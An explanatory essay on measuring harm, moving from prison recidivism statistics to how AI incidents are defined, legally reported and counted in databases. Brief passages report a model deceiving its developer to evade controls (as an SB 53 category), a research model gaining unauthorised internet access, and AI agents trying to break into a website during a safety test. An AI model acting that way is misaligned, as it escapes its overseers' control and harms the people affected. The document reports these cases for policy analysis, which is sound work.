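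Counting each person only once within the year, as the Bureau does, does little to reduce the bias, because few people leave prison twice in twelve months. The bias arises because people who return to prison are overrepresented among those released in a given year. Among people born between 1965 and 1970 who had been in prison in Georgia, 54.1% never went back, but they made up only 26.1% of the people from those birth years released in a typical year between 2000 and 2005.

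Rhodes and colleagues corrected for this by giving each person who left prison in 2000 a weight. Someone released three times over the fifteen years had roughly three chances in fifteen of being in the 2000 group, compared with one in fifteen for someone released once, and so counts for a third as much. Researchers use the same correction when they survey visitors at a park gate to learn about everyone who uses the park, including people who come once a year.

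Rhodes and colleagues also give a simple model of the bias. If people enter prison at random, λ times a year on average, the chance that a person enters at least once in W years is 1 − e^(−λW). Suppose a population has equal numbers of high-risk people, who enter once every two years on average, and low-risk people, who enter once every twenty. The high-risk people will outnumber the others by ten to one in any one year's releases, but by only about 1.9 to one in a list of everyone who enters at least once in fifteen years. The longer list still overrepresents frequent returners, but much less.

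Rhodes stated the finding more strongly in an article for a London School of Economics blog. Using data from 17 states for 2000 to 2012, he reported that 68% of people never return to prison, 20% return once and 11% return more than once. He argued that this disproves the common belief that American prisons are a revolving door. He also thought most single returns were for technical violations, though he called the data "not definitive". The California study gives some reason to think that at least some of those returns involved crime.

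In the 2019 study, "never return" also has a narrow meaning, which is never going back to prison in the same state for more than thirty days within the years covered. A man who later served three weeks in a county jail, or three years in another state's prison, would count as never having returned. The finding can therefore be true even though police arrest most people within a few years of their release.

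Counting releases is the right way to estimate how many of the people leaving prison this year will return, which a prison department needs to know to plan beds or test a training course. Counting people shows how many of those who ever go to prison keep going back. A politician who says that half of all former prisoners go back is applying a figure for releases to everyone who has been to prison.

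Alper and colleagues found that 23% of people released from prison in 2005 accounted for half of the group's arrests over nine years. A policy that worked only on that 23% could greatly reduce the number of arrests but hardly change the share of people arrested at least once.

### The case for wider measures, and for simple ones

The National Academies' committee concluded that recidivism is "an imprecise proxy at best" for a return to criminal behaviour. One of its objections is that a yes-or-no measure counts a man who shoplifts after four years the same as one who commits a robbery in his first week. It recommended recording how serious the new offences are, how often they happen and how long a person goes without one. Blumstein and Nakamura used arrest records in this way. They found that the risk of arrest for people with an arrest record falls to about that of the general population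 after 4.4 to 8.5 years, depending on the offence and the person's age at first arrest.

The committee also wanted to measure other kinds of success, including in health, housing, work, education and family ties. A person may reunite with his children and find a doctor but still have no job, and a recidivism rate doesn't measure any of this. The rate also depends on local conditions. Someone who lives more than an hour from the nearest treatment for opioid addiction has a harder task than someone who lives next door to a clinic, so a prison that releases most of its people to places far from treatment will tend to look worse.

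These are good reasons to collect more information but weaker reasons to stop using recidivism rates. The committee itself reports that training and job programmes have had little effect on official measures of recidivism, and that researchers have not confirmed the theory that jobs and stable housing lead people away from crime. If so, a rise in employment among former prisoners would be welcome but would be weak evidence that they were harming fewer people. Wider measures also cost more, because researchers have to find and interview people. And an agency with twenty indicators can usually find one that has improved.

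A simple recidivism rate is less useful when states calculate it differently. The Council of State Governments found that American states differ in the length of follow-up, the outcome they measure and the people they include. For this reason, the CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* compares each state with its own past instead of ranking the states. The National Academies want common definitions as well as more measures.

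The Bureau of Justice Statistics already offers something close to a compromise. Its online tool, announced in *Introducing the Recidivism Patterns Explorer (RPE), the redesigned PRAT* (2026), gives arrest, conviction and return-to-prison rates side by side for the 2005, 2008 and 2012 groups. Users can break each rate down by age, offence and criminal history. Adding housing or health data would not require anyone to stop publishing these three rates.

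### What carries over to AI systems

A follow-up period suits people because someone released from prison is still the same person three years later. AI systems often change sooner than that. The delivery robots in the earlier example ran on their April software for about six months before the company changed it, so that version can't have a one-year injury rate. The company could compare the first three months of each version, but evenings are darker from October to December than from April to June, which could also affect the injury rates.

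Withdrawals are a bigger problem for measuring chatbot harm than deaths are for the Bureau. Suppose companies launch 100 chatbots in January. By the end of June, eight have contributed to a serious injury and their makers have withdrawn them. Four of the other 92 contribute to one by the end of the year, so 12% of the chatbots have contributed to a serious injury within the year. A researcher who removed the withdrawn chatbots, as the Bureau removes people who die, would get four out of 92, or about 4%.

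Counting each chatbot up to the day it was withdrawn would fix this example. It would not be enough if companies also withdrew chatbots that had begun to behave badly but had not yet hurt anyone. Those chatbots would probably have been more dangerous than the ones that stayed in use, so the record of the remaining chatbots would be a poor guide to what the withdrawn ones would have done. Such records should include why each chatbot was withdrawn as well as when.

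Follow-up of downloadable models, by contrast, has no natural end, and harms may come to light late, as they did with former Guantánamo detainees. Researchers therefore have to choose an end date and apply it to every model they compare.

The difference between counting releases and counting people has a close parallel in AI incidents. Suppose that of twelve chatbots, one has been involved in 30 incidents, five in one each and six in none. Half of the chatbots have had no incidents, but one accounts for 30 of the 35. A regulator deciding which company to inspect should count incidents, while someone asking how common harmful chatbots are should count products. A study that draws its cases from an incident database will mostly describe the chatbot with 30 incidents, which may be unusually dangerous or may just have far more users.

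The Bureau's comparison of 1994 and 2005 also suggests tracking serious AI harms separately. If reporting improves, recorded minor harms are likely to increase most, because people were already more likely to report the serious ones. Separate counts of deaths or hospital admissions would therefore help show whether a rise in the total came from better reporting, though a hospital can record an injury without anyone mentioning that an AI system was involved.

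Prison researchers can identify people by their fingerprints, which gives them a large advantage over people who count AI incidents. On average, 99% of the prison records in the Bureau's 2005 study carried an identification number based on fingerprints, which let the statisticians find a person's later arrests in any state. They failed to obtain criminal records for only 682 of 69,279 people. No similar identifier connects an injury to an AI model. A newspaper may name the product but not the version, and if one company built its product on another's model, the injured person may not know which model it was.

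## Deciding which events count as AI incidents

Each organisation that counts AI incidents has to choose its own definition, because no authority decides what counts as one in the way that police decide what counts as an arrest. Almost any definition would include a delivery robot knocking a man down and breaking his hip. Organisations disagree about cases where a person's mistake also contributed to the harm, or where nobody has been harmed yet.

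### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's definitions are the closest to a common standard, and both EU officials and the editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to align their terms with them. Under Perset and Aranda's definition, an AI incident occurs when a system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. Each part of this definition covers more than it may seem to. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

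"Use" includes deliberate misuse and uses the maker never intended, so an incident doesn't require a fault in the system. The app used to make the fake nude pictures in Almendralejo was part of an incident even if it worked as designed.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" broadens the definition more than any other. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, sort the possible links between a system and a harm into six categories. They call the link direct if the system was the main cause, contributed to the harm, or failed to act when it should have, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment. They call it indirect if someone misused the system or relied on it too much, if a developer, operator or user made an error, or if the system worked as intended but broke the law.

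One of their examples of user error is a self-driving car that starts to change lanes because it has detected a collision. The driver, who doesn't know about the collision, stops the lane change. Any harm that follows still counts as an AI incident, even though the software was right. Recording such cases makes sense if the aim is to learn how interactions between drivers and software go wrong, but a total that includes them doesn't measure how often AI systems make mistakes.

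The list of harms is also broad. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, disinformation and hate speech under rights, and financial losses under property. They set no minimum loss, so on a literal reading, a chatbot causes an AI incident if it misquotes a refund policy and costs a customer ten euros.

A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious breach of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Perset and Aranda let each country decide what "serious" means, so comparing national totals is risky. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The same failure of an AI-controlled water plant could therefore be a disaster in a small town but only a serious incident in a city with a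 second plant.

The definition of a hazard requires only that something "could plausibly lead to" an incident, without saying how probable the harm must be. It includes near misses, which are countable events, but also features of a system's design, training or surroundings, which are much harder to count. If all fifty robots in a delivery fleet have a camera that fails to detect dark clothing at dusk, an editor could record one hazard or fifty, and could argue for recording a new one each evening. Plausibility also depends on what the editor already knows. An editor who has just read about a death linked to a chatbot will probably find another such death easier to imagine.

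### What the OECD's reporting form asks for

In March 2025, Perset, Aranda and Rispal published the common reporting framework, which is essentially a standard form for describing incidents and hazards. They started with 88 candidate questions from two AI incident databases, a portal for product recalls and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept 29 questions, ten because they appeared in at least three of the four sources and the other 19 because they covered something important that the ten did not.

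Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the link between the AI system and the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it are optional.

It makes sense to keep the list of mandatory fields short because an injured person may not know which model was involved and may give up on a form that requires an answer. But analysts who count incidents need the optional fields most. They can't place an incident in a trend without its date, or divide a product's incidents by its use without knowing which product was involved. Countries that adopt the form may make more fields mandatory, and the date would be a sensible first choice.

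The severity field runs from hazard to disaster, so a database that uses the form can include events of every severity and let readers filter them. But the person who fills in the form chooses the severity, and a company and a grieving family may rate the same event differently.

### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database requires less proof than the OECD's wording appears to require. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". They explain that admission usually depends on whether someone alleges that a case meets the criteria. Editors can therefore work quickly from news reports without settling what caused the harm, but the database can include false allegations.

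Two years after the database opened, its editors had a backlog of reports that did not describe an incident. One was about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned in general terms that deepfakes could endanger online relationships, and a third described research in which small changes to street signs fooled an image recognition system. McGregor and colleagues created a second category, called issues, for reports of harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has detected.

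Issues look much like the OECD's hazards, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, planned to align the two definitions. Near misses would still be classified differently. For example, Uber's self-driving cars running red lights are an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the cars could report different numbers of incidents.

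The third category is the variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. A popular chatbot that invents facts in only a tiny share of its answers may still mislead thousands of people, and editors could not write an entry for each of them. Grouping the cases keeps the database readable and gives engineers many examples of one fault. But the number of entries then mostly reflects how many kinds of failure people have found, so it could stay flat while the number of people harmed rose steeply.

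Paeth and colleagues describe several cases that fit none of the categories neatly. In one, Dutch officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

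Car crashes can also be hard to separate into distinct incidents. US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that covered more than a dozen fatal accidents, and reports of this kind often lack the technical details an editor would need to tell one crash from another. In the YouTube case, the victim is hard to identify. The site's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer was clearly injured, but the editors included the case because they consider polarised politics a harm to society.

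Some facts about incidents will remain unknown whatever the rules. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues note that this may be impossible to determine. Companies may not have kept the relevant logs, even where the law requires them to report. Paeth and colleagues propose recording the uncertainty. One classification scheme that researchers apply to the database marks each technical fact as either known or potential, so readers can exclude the uncertain ones.

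### What the law requires companies to report

Legal definitions of an AI incident are usually narrower than the ones volunteers use. Volunteers can debate a hard case for weeks, but a company that faces a fine needs to know quickly whether it has to report. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's rules, which date from August 2023, require companies to report "illegal content", so they define an incident by the system's output rather than by any injury.

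The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in almost the same words as the OECD. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and some safety components of regulated products.

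Article 73 also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared that September and interprets "directly or indirectly" more strictly than the OECD does. It counts a harm only if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have, without the system's failure. The guidance also limits the duty to report to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, whereas the OECD counts misuse whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

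Some of the draft's tests of seriousness are more exact than others. An injury that puts someone in hospital is serious. Damage to property must leave it unfit for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. Interference with fundamental rights must be significant and on a large scale, although the Act itself doesn't contain those words. Disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, so a three-day regional power cut caused by an AI failure would not qualify on that ground if engineers then fully restored the supply.

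A provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that affects people across several countries. Article 73 requires national authorities to pass the reports to the Commission but does not require anyone to publish them.

Article 73 does not cover whole classes of harm, including those involving motor vehicles and aircraft, which have their own safety rules. For AI in medical devices, providers report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, so a death caused by a faulty AI diagnosis would normally be reported to the medical device authorities. A count of Article 73 reports will therefore leave out some serious AI harms in Europe, and anyone who wants a full total will have to combine several registers and remove duplicates.

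Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending text on EUR-Lex postpones the sections that define high-risk systems but not Article 73 itself. The duty to report therefore appears to be in force already but to cover no high-risk systems until December 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties when lawmakers agreed to the delay.

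Even after that date, the rules will cover systems already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. Reports will probably rise for several years as new systems replace old ones, whether or not AI becomes more dangerous. The amendment also moves machinery out of Article 73 and requires the Commission to add similar requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Article 73 would then probably no longer cover the delivery robots in the earlier example.

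Article 55 of the Act, which already applies, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), under the amendment the AI Office also receives reports about AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about which events these duties cover. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggested that the Act may not have covered an event that OpenAI reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argued that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable but that future ones might not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission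 was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If some companies report whenever they are in doubt and others only when they must, the cautious ones will appear to have more incidents.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than a specified, very large amount of computing. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke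 such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The clearest difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

| | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | What the public sees | Applies from |
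|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm; irreversible infrastructure disruption; large-scale breach of rights | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | No duty to publish | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident involving the model | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No duty to publish | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
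| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Yearly report from a state office | January 2027 |

### Five events under each definition

These definitions differ widely, as several real events show. A fourteen-year-old died after months of talking with a chatbot on Character.AI. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, a fabricated video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). In California, driverless Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, though the company said there was no collision. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly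 by hijacking one of its AI tools. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The table treats each event as if it had happened where and when the law in question applies.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California and New York |
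|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after chatbot conversations | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Incident, once someone alleges it | Probably not under Article 73; possibly under Article 55 | Probably not |
| Fabricated video of a candidate | Incident | Incident | Probably not | No |
| Driverless car in a road closure | Hazard | Incident or issue, depending on what prevented harm | No | No |
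| Theft through a hijacked AI tool | Incident, probably serious | Incident | Probably not | Only if a frontier model acted with no meaningful human oversight |
| Research model's internet access | Hazard, if it did no harm | Incident or issue | Probably not, without harm | Only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls |

The chatbot case is the most surprising, because laws written for severe harm may not cover a death. A companion chatbot doesn't clearly belong to any of the EU's high-risk categories, so Article 73 may not apply, however strong the evidence. Article 55 would apply only if the chatbot ran on one of the most capable general-purpose models. In California, a single death counts if the developer lost control of a frontier model or someone accessed its weights without authorization, but neither happens when a chatbot answers its user in the ordinary way.

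It is hard to say what harm the video did. The OECD counts disinformation and damage to a person's reputation as breaches of rights, so nobody has to show that the video changed a vote. Countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure can file the video under infrastructure, while others can file it under harm to communities, which would confuse comparisons by type of harm. The EU's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general video generator is not intended for that.

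The OECD and the AI Incident Database classify the road closure differently because they treat near misses differently. Under the database's editorial guide, the event would probably be an incident if a worker had to jump clear, but not if the car detected its error and stopped. It would not count under the EU's Article 73, which requires actual harm and excludes motor vehicles anyway.

The theft is well above California's $1 billion threshold. But the law also requires that a frontier model carried out the attack or theft with no meaningful human oversight, and at Binance human hackers appear to have directed the work. In the EU, a company's internal tool is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The OECD's definition has neither restriction, so the theft counts if the tool helped lead to the loss.

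In OpenAI's case, the event to classify is the model's access to the internet, and the pause was the company's response to it. The OECD allows for hazards at any stage of a system's life, so the event can count as a hazard even though the model was unreleased. A count of harms after release would exclude it. Counting pauses would be a mistake, because the count would miss a company that discovered the same access and continued training.

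### Broad and narrow definitions

The main argument for a broad definition is that it gives earlier warning. If several of the delivery robots' near misses involved people in dark clothing, the company could improve the cameras before a robot hit someone. The European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as the first purpose of Article 73, but providers have nothing to report until a serious harm has occurred, so their reports can only give warning of later accidents.

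Broad definitions also suit harms that build up slowly. A single wrongful accusation of benefit fraud may look like a clerical error, and it takes many such accusations to reveal a faulty algorithm. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" in their definition of a serious incident partly because smaller incidents could add up to a serious one.

A definition of an AI incident can be too broad to measure anything useful. Paeth and colleagues mention a proposal to record "algorithmic troubles", events that make people anxious or concerned about how an algorithm works. Recording these events would catch some problems very early, but the total would rise and fall with public mood. It could go up after a frightening film even if every AI system had become safer.

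Narrow definitions are better for comparisons because two countries can agree more easily on whether a person died or went into hospital than on whether a death was plausible. Narrow counts are also harder to inflate with hypothetical dangers. Finally, narrow rules spare authorities unnecessary reports. The Commission's draft argues that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action.

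Narrow counts also have weaknesses. A company can sometimes stay below the threshold by describing a disruption as reversible. Small numbers vary by chance too, so a 50% increase from two deaths to three may not reflect a real change.

Which events should count also depends on the purpose of the count. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems in other industries rarely succeed both in helping people learn from accidents and in holding companies responsible for them. A pilot or an engineer is less likely to voluntarily report a near miss to an agency that can fine the company. This favours a broad, voluntary system for learning and a separate, narrow reporting requirement backed by penalties.

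A database that isn't tied to penalties can avoid much of the conflict by accepting hazards, near misses and harms of every size, labeling each one, and publishing a separate total for each label. Editors would have to read and grade many minor reports, and someone would still have to decide which cases are serious. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for when a country should take an AI incident to other governments, and proposed some of their own.

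### When the definition changes partway through

Suppose a database records 40 harms a year and leaves out the 30 near misses that also happen each year. In July 2026 its editors start including near misses, which adds 15 to that year's total and 30 to the next. The published totals are 40 for 2025, 55 for 2026 and 70 for 2027. The number of harms and near misses was the same each year, but the totals appear to show steady growth because the mid-year change spread the increase over two years.

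The editors can repair the series in two ways. The much easier way is to remove the near misses from the later years, which leaves 40, 40 and 40. This works as long as they labelled each near miss when they recorded it.

Adding near misses to the earlier period is harder, because the editors had no reason to look for them then. Suppose they search their old files and the news archives and find only 12 of the 30 near misses from 2025, and 6 of the 15 from the first half of 2026. The revised totals are 52, 61 and 70, which still rise even though the actual number of events did not. Recounting under the narrower definition is therefore safer, unless the editors kept the reports they rejected. The AI Incident Database's backlog would have been valuable because it kept reports that did not meet the old definition, so editors could still check them against a new one.

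Some changes, such as those to the Guantánamo wording, widen a definition in one respect and narrow it in another. Each version then covers some events that the other excludes, so the editors have to go back to the original reports and apply one complete definition to every year.

The people applying the definition can change as well. Paeth and colleagues found that annotators still classified some cases differently after repeated work on definitions and examples, partly because of their cultural and personal experience. A good recount would therefore have the same reviewers classify a mix of old and new cases, with the dates hidden where possible, so that a new editor's habits are not mistaken for a change in how often AI causes harm.

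## Collecting reports in public incident databases

A public incident database can include only harms that somebody has written about. Its compilers work from news articles, court filings and official notices, so their totals depend on what victims report and what journalists and editors cover, as well as on how often AI systems cause harm.

### How an event gets lost

In an invented case, a retired teacher gets a phone call in her grandson's voice. The caller says he has crashed a car and needs €3,000 by the evening, so she sends the money. The caller is a fraudster who used an AI tool to copy the voice from a video the grandson had posted online. Suppose 1,000 people fall for the same trick in one year. Their cases can drop out of the record at six points.

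1. Nobody notices. Some victims never mention the money to their grandson and so never learn that the call was false. The other 800 find out.
2. Nobody links the harm to AI. Half of the 800 assume that the caller was a good mimic, which leaves 400.
3. The matter stays private. Most victims are ashamed, or their bank refunds them and they let it drop. Only 100 speak about it publicly.
4. No newspaper covers it. Editors have printed similar stories before and run only 20 of the 100.
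5. Nobody submits the article to a database, and no software finds it. Ten articles get through.
6. The database rejects it, perhaps because the article gives no reason to think the voice was artificial. Eight cases become entries.

The recording probability, or the chance that a harm is counted, is therefore 0.8%. It is the product of the six chances, so it changes in proportion to each of them. If the number of frauds stays the same the next year but newspapers become more interested in voice cloning and cover 40 of the 100 public cases, the database will gain 16 entries instead of eight.

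These proportions are made up, but incident databases do miss some incidents. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of the resulting articles (quoted in Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

A business survey gives a rough idea of how many AI incidents go unrecorded. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes a survey in which 8% of organisations said they had experienced AI incidents in 2025. Half of those reported between three and five. The AI Incident Database, which the review uses for its main count, recorded 362 incidents worldwide that year. Managers may count small mishaps that a database editor would reject, and the companies surveyed may not be typical. But 8% of just 10,000 companies would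 be 800 companies, more than twice the number of incidents in the database.

### How the main collections work

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the event to qualify and group all reports of the same event under one numbered entry. By the time Paeth and colleagues described the work, 96 named submitters had helped collect more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites.

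Many reports come from organizations outside the press. In mid-November 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database displayed its five latest reports, and only one came from a news agency. The others were notices from a Slovenian medical association, a Japanese city government, a New York medical school and the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had tried to break into Epoch AI's website during another firm's safety test.

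The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of submitters and editors to collect reports. According to the OECD, the commercial service Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that seem to cover the same event. About 1,000 of these groups concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.

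The software then classifies each article and gives the event the most common label. If two out of three articles describe only a possible harm, the event is labelled a hazard rather than an incident. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match. Between 10 and 30 events a day remain after this process, depending on which of the OECD's figures one uses. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say.

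The monitor's total includes hazards as well as incidents, so it can't be read as a number of harms. The hazards include much more than near misses. Among 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, eight were hazards. Seven were warnings, studies or calls for action, including a speech by China's minister of state security and a UN official's appeal for regulation. The eighth was the launch of a Meta product that worried privacy experts.

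The AI Incident Tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and does not collect its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models sort the reports under five classification schemes so that researchers can follow particular kinds of harm. To check the sorting, the team compared eight models with two expert reviewers in a pilot study. The tracker makes the database easier to analyse, but it can't confirm the database's totals, because any incident missing from the database would also be missing from the tracker.

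The fourth collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, also indexes public reports. As its name suggests, its scope is wider than that of the AI Incident Database, since a controversy need not involve harm and an automated system need not use AI. The two collections' totals are therefore not comparable.

| | Who selects the cases | What one entry is | Size | Languages |
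|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | A harm or near miss | Entry numbers up to 1,828 in November 2026 | Mostly English, with some searches in other languages |
| OECD monitor | Language models | An incident or hazard in the news | 17,000 to 17,600 in September 2026 | Many |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody; it reuses the AI Incident Database | An entry in that database | Follows the database | Follows the database |

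The range for the OECD monitor reflects a drop in its displayed total, from about 17,629 entries around 14 September to about 17,048 two days later. The OECD has been reclassifying entries from before November 2024, when it replaced its older software, and this may explain the drop. Anyone who cites the total should give the date they looked it up.

### Reports, entries and people

Counting reports as incidents inflates some totals much more than others. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, downloaded the whole AI Incident Database in August 2024 and found 3,545 reports of 721 incidents, or about five per incident. A search of the OECD monitor for American incidents affecting workers returned 600 incidents with 6,744 reports, or about eleven per incident.

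The number of reports per incident mostly reflects how much the story interests journalists. Ledford notes that the Hollywood strikes, in which writers and actors demanded limits on AI, received heavy coverage regardless of how much AI-related harm the industry faced.

Counting entries avoids that problem, but entries can cover very different amounts of harm. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and the AI Incident Database has a separate entry for each crash. It has only one entry for Waymo robotaxis driving into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Another single entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. A comparison of delivery robots with robotaxis, or of crashes with scams, would therefore depend heavily on how editors grouped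 the events.

Editors often have little choice about how to group events, as with the fatal Tesla crashes that regulators investigated together. Paeth and colleagues point out that disinformation campaigns are also hard to divide into separate incidents, because the same network may publish fakes for years and change its methods.

The OECD's software has the opposite problem of splitting one event into several entries. On 12 September 2026, the monitor added one entry about the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI calling for slower AI development, and another about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to slow it. Both entries appear to come from the same round of news.

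Two days later, the monitor recorded Iowa's plan for distributing settlement money from Meta as an incident. The settlement was over harm to teenagers that was years old and had already been in the news, so the monitor may well have counted that harm before. Such follow-up stories become more common as lawsuits reach court, so the total could rise even if new harms did not.

A researcher can estimate how much duplicates inflate the total by checking a random sample of entries by hand. If 30 of 200 sampled entries repeat an earlier one, the number of separate events is probably about 15% below the published total. The researcher should recalculate this correction for each year, because the share of duplicates may change.

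### Reading the yearly totals

Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. With hazards excluded, the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months. At that average rate, the monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

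Stanford HAI describes the increase in both databases as consistent and sharp. The people who compile them are more cautious about the cause. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though its team told a 2026 conference that incidents were a stable share of all AI-related events in the news.

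Dividing incident reports by the total amount of AI news is a sensible way to adjust for growing attention, and the result weakens the case that AI is becoming more dangerous. But it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the ratio without preventing any harm.

Editors' work also affects the totals. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a series of articles about new entries (Atherton, 2025). It added 108 from November to January, as Atherton reported in February 2026, then 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. By mid-November it had added at least 210 more.

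In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains part of the jump to 148. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least fifteen of the new entries, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Many new entries also describe events from earlier years. Of the first 100 in that batch, at least 40 have dates before 2026, including 32 from 2025. One concerns a woman in Maryland whom police arrested in June 2021, allegedly after relying on a facial recognition match. Her case entered the database about five years later.

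The total for a recent year is nearly always too low because some events are entered late. The 32 events from 2025 were added after Stanford HAI published its count of 362, and they would raise that count by about 9%. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) both warn that totals for past years change. A fair comparison would give each year the same follow-up time, for example by counting the 2024 events that editors had entered by March 2025 and the 2025 events entered by March 2026.

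Late entries make growth look too small, but it can also look too large if the starting year was undercounted. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, according to its own analysis because of a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI have risen eightfold since 2022. Some of that rise may be due to the low 2022 count, although later searches may have added some of the missing incidents. The undercount probably doesn't explain all of an eightfold increase.

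### Which harms reach the databases

Stanford HAI says that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and highly visible incidents, and that less accessible regions may be underrepresented. Atherton found some direct evidence of this in early 2026 by searching news and fact-checking services in southeastern Europe, which had reported fake medical advertisements from 2024 and 2025 in Albania, Bulgaria and Croatia. If one editor can find this many cases by searching the press of a few small countries, a lack of entries from other countries is weak evidence that AI has done little harm there.

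The OECD monitor covers more languages, but an automated search can only find what newspapers report, and that differs between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and between outlets with different politics. A database will tend to fill up with stories about jobs where newspapers write mostly about jobs, and with deepfakes of politicians where they write mostly about elections.

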